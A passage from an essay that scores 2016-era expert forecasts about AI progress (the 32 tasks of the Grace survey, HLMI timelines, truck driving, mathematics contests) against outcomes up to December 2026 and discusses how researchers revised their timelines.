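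In May 2015, Alexander published a list of researchers in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* to refute the claim that no real expert took the risk seriously. He considered only prominent professors with many highly cited papers and respected scientists at large companies. Each had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from AI or about a "singularity" (a point at which machines rapidly outstrip people) arriving fairly soon. Ten living researchers qualified, including Russell, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Alexander also listed Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good, who had both written decades earlier about machines surpassing people.

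Ten names disprove "no real expert", but they can't show how many experts agreed with them, because Alexander chose them for their opinions. One of them, David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, thought he was in a small minority. He wrote that most academics in computer science dismissed any talk of real success in AI. He thought it more rational to admit that nobody could predict when it would come, and recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of the field, used to say it would take between five and five hundred years.

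The list also mixes views about when advanced AI will arrive with views about its danger, much as Etzioni's headline did a year later. A researcher could qualify by expecting a singularity soon, even without fearing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed the prospect. A reader who saw only the post's title could easily mistake him for a researcher who was worried about AI.

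Alexander did not want readers to conclude that the field had split into two camps. He argued that the sceptics mostly made two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish, and that the people who worried about AI accepted both. The sceptics often accepted that some research on the risk was worthwhile. A journalist could have quoted LeCun in support of either side. He told Popular Science that human-level AI was so difficult that superintelligence was moot for the foreseeable future, but when another interviewer asked him to clarify his position, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it".

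The signatures on a 2015 open letter partly support Alexander's reading. The letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. According to Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, its signatories included LeCun, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Etzioni, as well as Bostrom, Hawking and Musk. The letter was mild enough for all of them to sign, so their signatures show that they supported the research but not that they were equally worried.

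The 2016 researcher survey later gave Alexander's argument a better test. Only about one in nine respondents wanted society to give AI safety research less priority than it already had, which fits his claim that few experts objected to such work. But he had also said he thought the real disagreement between the two groups was over whether AI might improve itself too quickly for people to respond. The respondents were divided on that question, with only half thinking the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong.

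## Which predictions have reached their dates, and did they come true?

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey also made forecasts about 32 much narrower tasks, which are easier to mark right or wrong than opinions about an intelligence explosion. Some respondents named the year by which they thought AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do a task. According to the medians that AI Impacts published, those dates were at most ten years away for 28 of the tasks, so all 28 had passed by the end of June 2026. The other four were two tasks in mathematics, writing a bestselling novel, and translating a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document.

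### When is a task "feasible"?

Respondents had to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. This separates what AI can do from what companies think is worth paying for, but it makes scoring a matter of judgement. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because nobody may have tried.

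One task was to beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II at least half the time, given a video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, but it took much of its information directly from the game's software, and its results did not show that it could win half its games against the very best players. DeepMind then moved on to other projects, so we don't know whether it could have done the full task within another year.

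The definition also makes it hard to tell when a forecast has failed. If a lab first performs a task in early 2027, the task was probably feasible in mid-2026, so a forecast for mid-2026 that looks wrong in December 2026 could still turn out to be right. The team that repeated the survey in 2019 avoided these problems by asking when each task would be "achieved and made public", according to *Forecasting AI Progress*.

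### The score in early 2023

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, assessed all 32 tasks about six and a half years after the survey. He counted a task as feasible only if somebody had publicly done it. To allow for the "less than a year" in the survey's definition of feasible, he compared the results with what respondents had forecast for five and a half years. Ten tasks met his standard, and the median forecasts implied that about nine would.

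The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Levermore also tested whether the respondents had been too hopeful or too cautious overall. Multiplying their predicted waits by 1.5 would have given a score of 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and dividing them by 1.5 would have given 0.29. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was 0.31, which suggests that the respondents knew something about which tasks AI would manage first.

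Levermore was cautious about what this showed. He thought the true number of successes could be anywhere from 7 to 15, since labs may have kept some results private and many of his verdicts were subjective. His probabilities were also crude. If the median forecasts were a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he used 10% as the chance within five and a half years. He also knew of no evidence that people who forecast well over a few years do so over decades.

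*Forecasting AI Progress* counts the task of outperforming professional testers on all Atari games as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark. But three years later, Levermore marked the same task as not met.

### The same tasks in December 2026

The table updates the scoring. "Met" means a public system does the task or clearly could. "Disputed" means the answer depends on how strictly one reads the definition, or nobody has run the test it describes. "Not met" means publicly known systems fall short. The second column gives the chance of success within ten years according to the respondents who named years, rounded to 10%, 50% or 90% as Levermore did. The third column gives his verdicts.

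| Task | Forecast for mid-2026 | February 2023 | December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 50% | Not met | Met | Leading models do this for most widely spoken languages |
| Translate a newly found language from one bilingual document | 10% | Not met | Not met | Models have needed more material |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films alone | 50% | Not met | Disputed | Similar training works, but with other data too |
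| Do phone banking as well as human operators | 90% | Not met | Disputed | Voice systems handle routine calls, less clearly the odd ones |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 50% | Met | Met | – |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | Not met | Disputed | The definition requires fooling an expert |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 90% | Met | Met | – |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 50% | Met | Met | – |
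| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 50% | Met | Met | – |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 50% | Not met | Met | Ordinary chatbots do this |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 10% | Not met | Disputed | AI can write a novel, but "good enough" to sell is hard to test |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 90% | Met | Met | – |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it | 50% | Not met | Disputed | Few objects are truly new to current models |
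| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 50% | Met | Met | – |
| Learn to sort long lists of numbers | 90% | Met | Met | – |
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 50% | Met | Met | – |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 50% | Not met | Met | Programs have recovered Newton's laws from simulated experiments |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 10% or less | Not met | Met | Perfect scores on the 2025 problems |
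| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 10% | Not met | Disputed | People still choose most of the problems |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 50% | Not met | Disputed | AI songs have done well on smaller charts |
| Imitate a new song by a particular artist | 50% | Not met | Disputed | The definition requires fooling experienced listeners |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 90% | Met | Met | – |
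| Explain a machine's moves in a game to a layperson | 50% | Met | Met | The explanation only has to feel complete |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | Not met | Disputed | The two scorers disagree about Agent57 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 90% | Not met | Not met | The best-known systems used far more play |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 90% | Not met | Not met | No public win, and little sign that leading labs have tried |
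| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 90% | Not met | Not met | AlphaStar fell short |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 50% | Not met | Not met | Known programs used millions of games |
| Play any new computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 50% | Not met | Disputed | Models learn some new games quickly, but "any" is a high bar |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 90% | Not met | Not met | Robots have been too slow |
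| Assemble any LEGO set | 50% | Not met | Not met | Robots have built only simple models |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 50% | Not met | Met | A robot beat the human half-marathon record |

By this count, 15 tasks are met, 10 are disputed and 7 are not met. Of the 28 tasks whose 50% dates have passed, 14 are met, 8 are disputed and 6 are not met.

The essay task may be the clearest change since 2023. Two weeks after Levermore marked it as not met, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US history exam, a test for American high-school students that includes essays. The task also requires the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which a newly written essay does, although a teacher may still suspect that a chatbot wrote it. The translation task is similar, because it required matching an untrained bilingual person, not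 a professional translator.

Phone banking is harder to judge because the definition includes unusual requests and requires that customers be no more annoyed than they would be with a person. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had announced after introducing a voice bot. This is one bank's experience with one system, and models have improved since, but judging the prediction by its definition requires this kind of evidence.

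Whether an AI song is "good enough to reach the US Top 40" is hard to judge, because reaching the chart depends on promotion and taste as well as on the music. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", a song by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. Topping that chart takes far fewer sales than reaching the Top 40.

The race shows how quickly a verdict on a forecast can change. Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026) recalls that only six of the 21 humanoid robots that started a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025 finished it. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) adds that all six took more than two and a half hours and that operators had to guide the robots throughout. Anyone scoring the forecast that month would have judged it hopeless. A year later, a robot named Flash won the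 same event in 50:26 while steering itself. The human world record is 57:20, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

Flash ran 21 km rather than 5 km, but at its average pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, and the human record is about 12 and a half minutes. Although Flash did not race the fastest runners directly, on any reasonable reading the task was feasible by April 2026, a few weeks before the ten years were up.

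Robots have done less well at manual tasks. By 2025 companies such as Physical Intelligence and Figure had shown robots folding clothes, but more slowly than a shop worker would. Several companies are working on this, so that may soon change. Assembling LEGO sets is probably further off, because the task's definition covers any set, including those with thousands of tiny parts, and rules out specialised hardware.

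The Go task is hard because it limits how much a program can practice. Grace and colleagues told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life. After about five million games, AlphaGo Zero, a successor from 2017, overtook the version that beat Lee, but that is still about a hundred times as many games as Lee had played. Since programs already beat every human player, labs have had little reason to train one on fewer games.

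### Truck driving

Truck driving is the only one of the four occupations in the 2016 survey whose predicted date has arrived. Respondents given either framing of the question typically gave it a 50% chance of being automatable within ten years, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2027. An occupation counts as automatable only when machines can do the whole job better and more cheaply than people.

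Driverless trucks can do part of a truck driver's job. In 2025 the American company Aurora began running trucks without a driver on the motorway between Dallas and Houston. But the job also includes driving on city streets, in loading yards and in bad weather, so the occupation as a whole does not yet count as automatable. This is weak evidence against the respondents' forecast, because they had given it only even odds.

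### Mathematics came decades early

The largest errors in the survey were in mathematics. Respondents who named years gave a median of 35 years for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates. Their median for a 10% chance was 15 years. The other respondents put the chance of AI doing this within ten years at 5%.

It took nine and a half years. Students sat the 2025 Putnam that December, and *LEAP* (2026) reports that the best of them scored 110 out of 120 and the median score was 2. The paper describes a system that solved all 12 problems, which systems from two other groups, Axiom and Project Numina, had already done. All three wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Numina's system used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, rather than one built for mathematics. *Putnam 2025 Problems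 in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports that a version of Claude also proved 10 of the 12 problems in Rocq, a different proof language. That version's training data ended in May 2025, so it could not have memorised the answers.

Students get six hours for the Putnam, and the definition doesn't specify whether that limit applies to machines. But results in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, support the same conclusion. In 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42, and a year later a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI model to get a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

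The other mathematical task was to come up with theorems that would have been good enough for the top journals of 2016 and to prove them "routinely and autonomously". The median forecast was ten years for a 10% chance and 50 years for an even chance. AI has met the four parts of this definition to different degrees.

The first is the quality of the theorems, which AI has clearly reached. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 research papers written by AI. They form 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Leech and colleagues put at least three of the problems at the level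 of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

The following month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct the next day. Mathematicians had long regarded the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as one of the most important open problems in their field.

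The second part is autonomy. OpenAI's results are a better example of this than the Riemann proof, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the proof for much of the way. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

AI seems to do this "routinely" by the standard of human research, though not by the standard of a calculator. OpenAI's model produced results for about 9% of the problems it received, and no mathematician could expect to solve that share of a long list of major open problems. In June 2026, the best model correctly answered six or seven of the ten research-level questions in a set called First Proof, which Howlett (2026) described as a C-minus in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

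The last part is the weakest. Finding a question worth asking is a large part of a mathematician's work, and these results do not test it, because OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis. The task is therefore best marked as disputed. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with an easier target. In January, its author predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the author had decided that the prediction had failed, but then found that the case was "more ambiguous" than it had seemed.

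Even allowing for the ambiguity, the 2016 forecast looks much too late. Its median date was 2066, and AI had met most of the definition forty years earlier.

### A Brier score for the ten-year forecasts

Levermore's method can now be applied to the full ten years. The people who named years gave, at the median, 19 tasks a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, nine tasks a 90% chance and four tasks a 10% chance (rounding up for the Putnam). These chances imply that about 18 tasks would be feasible. The actual number is between 15 and 25, depending on how many of the disputed tasks one accepts.

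That total is good, but a Brier score also depends on which tasks succeeded. Suppose first that every disputed task counts as a failure. The 19 forecasts of 50% each add 0.25, whatever happened. Of the nine tasks at 90%, four succeeded and add 0.01 each, while five failed and add 0.81 each. Of the four at 10%, the Putnam succeeded and adds 0.81, and the other three add 0.01 each. The score is

$$\frac{19(0.25) + 4(0.01) + 5(0.81) + 1(0.81) + 3(0.01)}{32} = \frac{9.68}{32} \approx 0.30.$$

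If every disputed task counts as a success, the score is 0.33. Either way, the score is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and much worse than the about 0.19 these forecasts would have averaged if they had been well calibrated.

The forecasts failed most clearly at their 90% dates. Nine tasks had reached those dates and, counting disputed tasks as failures, five had not been achieved, when about one failure would be expected. The five were phone banking, laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari task. The Putnam task was achieved before its 10% date. That puts six of 32 outcomes outside the range from 10% to 90%, which is not alarming in itself, since a fifth should fall outside it in the long run. The full set of Atari games may be a seventh, because Agent57 appeared before that task's 10% date.

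Three of the five are games, where the word "feasible" matters most. If a leading lab could have mastered StarCraft, Angry Birds and the Atari task within a year but chose to work on other things, those forecasts were right and the score improves from 0.30 to 0.23. Whether the researchers did better or worse than a coin flip therefore depends largely on what one believes about three games that the leading labs have mostly ignored. That seems to me a poor basis for calling them good or bad forecasters.

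Stretching or shrinking the forecast waits, as Levermore did, shows more clearly whether the respondents were too cautious. Multiplying the waits by 1.5 would have made the score worse (0.36 or more) however one judges the disputed tasks. Dividing them by 1.5 would also have made it worse (0.36) if those tasks count as failures, but better (0.29) if they count as successes. Overall, the respondents were not too optimistic about the pace of progress, and they may have been too cautious.

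The people who gave probabilities instead of years were even more cautious. Their median probabilities for ten years add up to about 13 expected successes, fewer than the 15 clear ones. Their Brier score is 0.28 if the disputed tasks count as failures and 0.39 if they count as successes, so it's unclear which way of asking produces better forecasts.

### Right about the pace, wrong about the order

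All six overdue tasks marked "not met" are either games or manual tasks for robots. None of the overdue tasks in language, code, images or music is a clear failure, and the most surprising early achievement was in mathematics. Levermore noticed part of this pattern in 2023, when he judged that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts predicted, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

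The combined forecasts that Grace and colleagues published show that the respondents knew little about the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. They gave 20 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years, and 10 of those (50%) have now clearly been achieved. Of the 12 tasks they expected to take longer, 5 (42%) have clearly been achieved.

The survey's timing may explain some of this. Respondents answered within weeks of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, when AI's most visible successes were in games, and it was natural to expect further progress there. Large language models did not yet exist. Labs later put most of their money into those models, which helped AI write essays, code and proofs but did little to help it play Angry Birds.

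Many respondents may also have had no real view about particular tasks. Among those who named years, the median answer for when AI would have an even chance of doing a task was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, including assembling LEGO and imitating Taylor Swift. Ten years is a natural answer when a task sounds hard but not impossible.

### How later respondents revised the dates

When researchers answered again in 2019, they gave earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 tasks, even though the 2019 survey asked when each task would be "achieved and made public", a harder test than "feasible" in 2016. The date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. Both changes were large, and at least the one for mathematics was in the right direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that advances in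 language models may have prompted the change for novels.

The near-term forecasts did less well. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the tasks in the comparison would be achieved by January 2022, but the 2019 team counted two, poker and Atari. Chance could explain the gap. In late 2019, respondents put the 50% date for Atari in 2024, but Agent57 appeared about six months after they answered.

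By contrast, Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks in the 2022 and 2023 surveys with the 2016 results and found later predicted dates for 15 of them, even though respondents now expected HLMI sooner. The predicted dates were also later for three of the four occupations, including truck driving, and earlier only for AI research. The surveyors had kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought AI could already do it.

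Some of these delays were sensible corrections. Respondents in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022, but robots still could not do it well that year. Some delays were also close to inevitable, because people asked how many years away something is will rarely answer "none". But poker was also on the list, and respondents in 2023 still gave it a future date, four years after a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals.

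In *Through a glass darkly*, Alexander (2023) took such answers as a sign that the later round of the survey was unreliable, because respondents often misjudged tasks that AI had already achieved. He was kinder about the first round, joking that its 352 respondents were the only people who had seen the AI revolution coming. But both rounds may have relied partly on guesses. Each respondent saw only a few randomly chosen tasks, so a computer vision specialist might have had to predict when AI would win at poker without having followed the subject. Someone in that position can judge how hard the task sounds, and would probably answer "five or ten years" in either 2016 or 2023.

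The habit does not fully explain the dates respondents gave, because they also reacted to news. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average shift across all 32 was one year earlier. But respondents reacted to AI in general more than to the particular task, which would explain why they came close on the number of tasks AI would master in ten years but did poorly at predicting which ones.

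## What can be said about forecasts whose dates lie ahead?

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has not yet arrived under any of the surveys' definitions. The Oxford poll's median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040, and the 2016 survey's aggregate forecast gave it the same chance by 2061. Neither forecast can be scored yet. Waiting will be of limited help, because HLMI will provide only one outcome to score, compared with 32 from the 2016 survey's list of tasks, and a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. For now, readers can check the parts of the forecasts that have already expired and how researchers changed their answers as news came in.

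### The parts that have expired

None of the 80 AAAI fellows who answered Etzioni's question in March 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. The question defined superintelligence as outdoing the best people in nearly every field, including, according to AI Impacts, wisdom and social skills. When the ten years ended in March 2026, some AI systems were better than nearly everyone at certain kinds of mathematics and programming, but none met that definition.

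The fellows' 80 out of 80 is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose a period and gave no probabilities. Someone who saw a 15% chance of superintelligence by 2026 would still have ticked a later box. The result also can't show which fellows understood AI better, since those who expected superintelligence in the 2030s and those who thought it would never arrive were equally right about the first ten years. The next period, from March 2026 to March 2041, will be more revealing because only six fellows chose it. If superintelligence arrives in those years, the other 74 will have been wrong.

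The median respondent in the Oxford poll gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. The year passed without a machine that could do most human professions, which was the outcome the respondent had considered 90% likely.

This is a weak test, because it barely distinguishes that respondent from a sceptic who put the chance at 1%. The sceptic gave the actual outcome a probability of 99% and the respondent gave it 90%, a ratio of 1.1. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by about 52% to 48%. If HLMI had arrived by 2022, the ratio would have been ten to one in the respondent's favour.

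A large set of such forecasts about unrelated events would be a good test. If 30 unrelated events each had a 10% chance, the probability that none happened would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. But the surveys of HLMI all concern the same event, so although the 2016 survey's 10% date, 2025, has also passed, that adds only three more years in which the event didn't happen.

A few older polls have had longer to run. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to reach adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom, taking their figures from his graph, report that 17% said 20 years, 19% said 50 and 25% said more than 50. Fifty years ended in 2022, so those who said "more than 50" were right, and those who said 20 were wrong by decades.

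At the 2006 anniversary conference, 123 people voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Six expected it within ten years and were wrong. Three chose 11 to 25 years, or between 2017 and 2031. If it happens by 2031, those three will have been more accurate than the other 120.

### How the forecasts moved

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the same words in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The aggregate forecast date for HLMI hardly changed over the first six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the next 14 months.

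| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | Wait for a 50% chance | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |

The drop does not seem to come from asking different people, since the four venues added in 2023 made almost no difference to the date. Among people who named years, the change was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). People who gave probabilities tend to expect longer waits, but in 2023 even their forecast put a 50% chance 34 years away, sooner than the combined forecast from the year before.

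Forecasts should change when there is news. What they should not do is change in a way that the forecaster could have seen coming. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2047 and knows that next year's models will alter that figure. Good models would raise it to 50%, and disappointing ones would lower it to 20%. Then 30% is the right figure today only if the chance of good models is one in three, since

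$$\tfrac{1}{3}(50\%) + \tfrac{2}{3}(20\%) = 30\%.$$

If the researcher is already sure the models will be good, the figure should be 50% now. Anyone who knows a forecast will rise on average has information that the forecast should already include.

The forecast only has to stay the same on average. In the example, the figure falls two times out of three, so an onlooker who always bet on a fall would usually win, even though the researcher has made no mistake. Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that lopsided patterns like this are normal when a question has a deadline. If a head of state could die on any day, the chance of a death before the end of the year shrinks a little with each week that passes without one, and very occasionally jumps to 100%. A run of small moves in one direction is therefore poor evidence of bad forecasting.

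The 2016 forecast gave HLMI somewhat less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. If researchers had learned nothing in those six years except that it hadn't arrived, their 50% date should have moved from 2061 to a few years later. Instead, it moved a year earlier, which suggests that they found progress slightly better than expected even before the large drop.

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August. ChatGPT appeared that November, and by the time the next survey opened in October 2023, researchers had also seen GPT-4 and two widely signed public letters about AI's dangers. If nobody could have foreseen that year's progress, 2060 was a fair summary of what researchers knew in the summer of 2022, but an easily changed one, because a year of news shortened the expected wait by a third. If researchers could have foreseen some of it, perhaps from the steady improvement of earlier language models,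 2060 was too late given the evidence they already had. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, and both are probably partly true. Either way, a writer who quoted 2060 or 2061 as the expert view should have attached a margin of well over a decade.

The shift looks smaller as a probability. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, and the actual curve was probably a little higher. The 2023 forecast gave 50% by 2047, so researchers as a group had raised the chance by perhaps 10 to 17 percentage points, a modest change. It moved the date by more than a decade because each extra year added little more than one percentage point to the forecast.

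The size of the changes also suggests that few respondents had rethought each question in detail. The expected wait fell from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation. Both fell by about 35%, as if respondents simply felt that everything was a third closer.

### Why a newer forecast is not the answer

Neither the 2016 nor the 2023 respondents had seen HLMI, so the 2023 estimate of 2047 does not show that the 2016 survey was wrong by 14 years. The 2023 respondents may have learned something important from ChatGPT, or they may have been influenced by a year of excitement. Their answers also still depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

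Being ahead of the crowd is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Lewis illustrates this with ten events that each have a 90% chance of happening. The crowd correctly gives each event 90%, while one forecaster gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, and the crowd's forecast for each of those rises towards 99% as evidence comes in, so the forecaster appears to have been early and right nine times out of ten. But the Brier score penalises the one miss so heavily that the forecaster scores 0.098, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.090.

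Other groups' forecasts have moved earlier, as the researchers' have. Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, found that every group of experts it looked at had shortened its estimates, and concluded that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. All of these people were reading the same news, so their agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

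A more promising check is whether people who expect HLMI soon are better at predicting what happens in AI over the next year. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers, forecast results for the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (\$16 billion against an actual \$30.4 billion).

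The respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, and were even slightly less accurate, though that difference could be chance. One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects a long wait for HLMI because he considers test scores weaker evidence of how close it is than others do. Accurate short-range forecasts can't settle that disagreement.

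### What informed people expect in December 2026

The earliest dates come mostly from people who run AI companies. On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years but defines it more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He has suggested testing whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity, which very few people could have done. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026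 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

These three know about models outsiders have not seen. They also raise money and recruit staff based on such expectations, so their forecasts need the same caution as the reassurances professional societies gave in 2016.

Erdil is among the better-known people who expect a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029. Even so, his median date for full automation was 2040, almost a century earlier than the 2016 survey's forecast. It is also earlier than most researchers in 2016 expected machines to manage surgery and AI research.

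Broader groups give later dates than the company heads. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel surveyed that spring gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it arrives at all.

### Real work, and AI that speeds up AI research

Much of the disagreement is about whether success at well-defined tasks will carry over to ordinary work. Models are improving quickly on tests of computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on one such test, OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

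In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model reached that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the way to it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard tests. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings mattered. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

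An employer might be delighted with a machine that did 82% of a good employee's work, but under the surveys' definitions it would not count as doing the job. Epoch AI's staff are also specialists, so a machine could fall short of them on their own work and still match a typical worker in many other jobs.

The other large uncertainty is how much AI will accelerate its own development, because an acceleration would make past rates of progress a poor guide. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

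The estimate is less firm than "twice as fast" suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The evidence from Google DeepMind is even less clear. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said a month later that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

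METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. If it does continue and extends from well-defined tasks to open-ended ones, the dates given by Legg and Hassabis become much easier to believe, but nobody has yet shown that it extends to open-ended tasks.

### Judging "at least decades" and "very unlikely"

The White House report of October 2016 contains two forecasts that can eventually be checked. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", which means at least two decades, or not before October 2036. In the covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years, a period that ends in the same month. Ten weeks later, the letter in a follow-up report from the Executive Office of the President (2016) repeated the sentence almost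 word for word but said only "unlikely", without explaining the change. The change matters because the two terms can imply different probabilities. Climate scientists, for example, use "very unlikely" for a chance of at most 10% and "unlikely" for anything up to 33%.

The flat claim is easy to judge once people agree on what counts as the machine. It is wrong if such a machine exists before October 2036, and right otherwise. The table lists what would have to exist before then to prove the claim wrong under each definition in use at the time.

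| Definition | What would prove "at least decades" wrong | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The council's general AI | A system that matches a person across the full range of cognitive tasks | Ahead of most people on many well-defined tasks, weaker on long and open-ended ones |
| HLMI in the Oxford poll | Machines that do most professions at least as well as a typical human | Within reach for parts of much office work, but not for most manual work |
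| HLMI in the 2016 survey | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Far off, since one lasting human advantage would keep the claim true |
| Full automation of labour | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Not complete even for truck driving |
| Superintelligence in the fellows poll | An intellect much smarter than the best people in practically every field | Comparable with the best people in parts of mathematics, but not across most fields |

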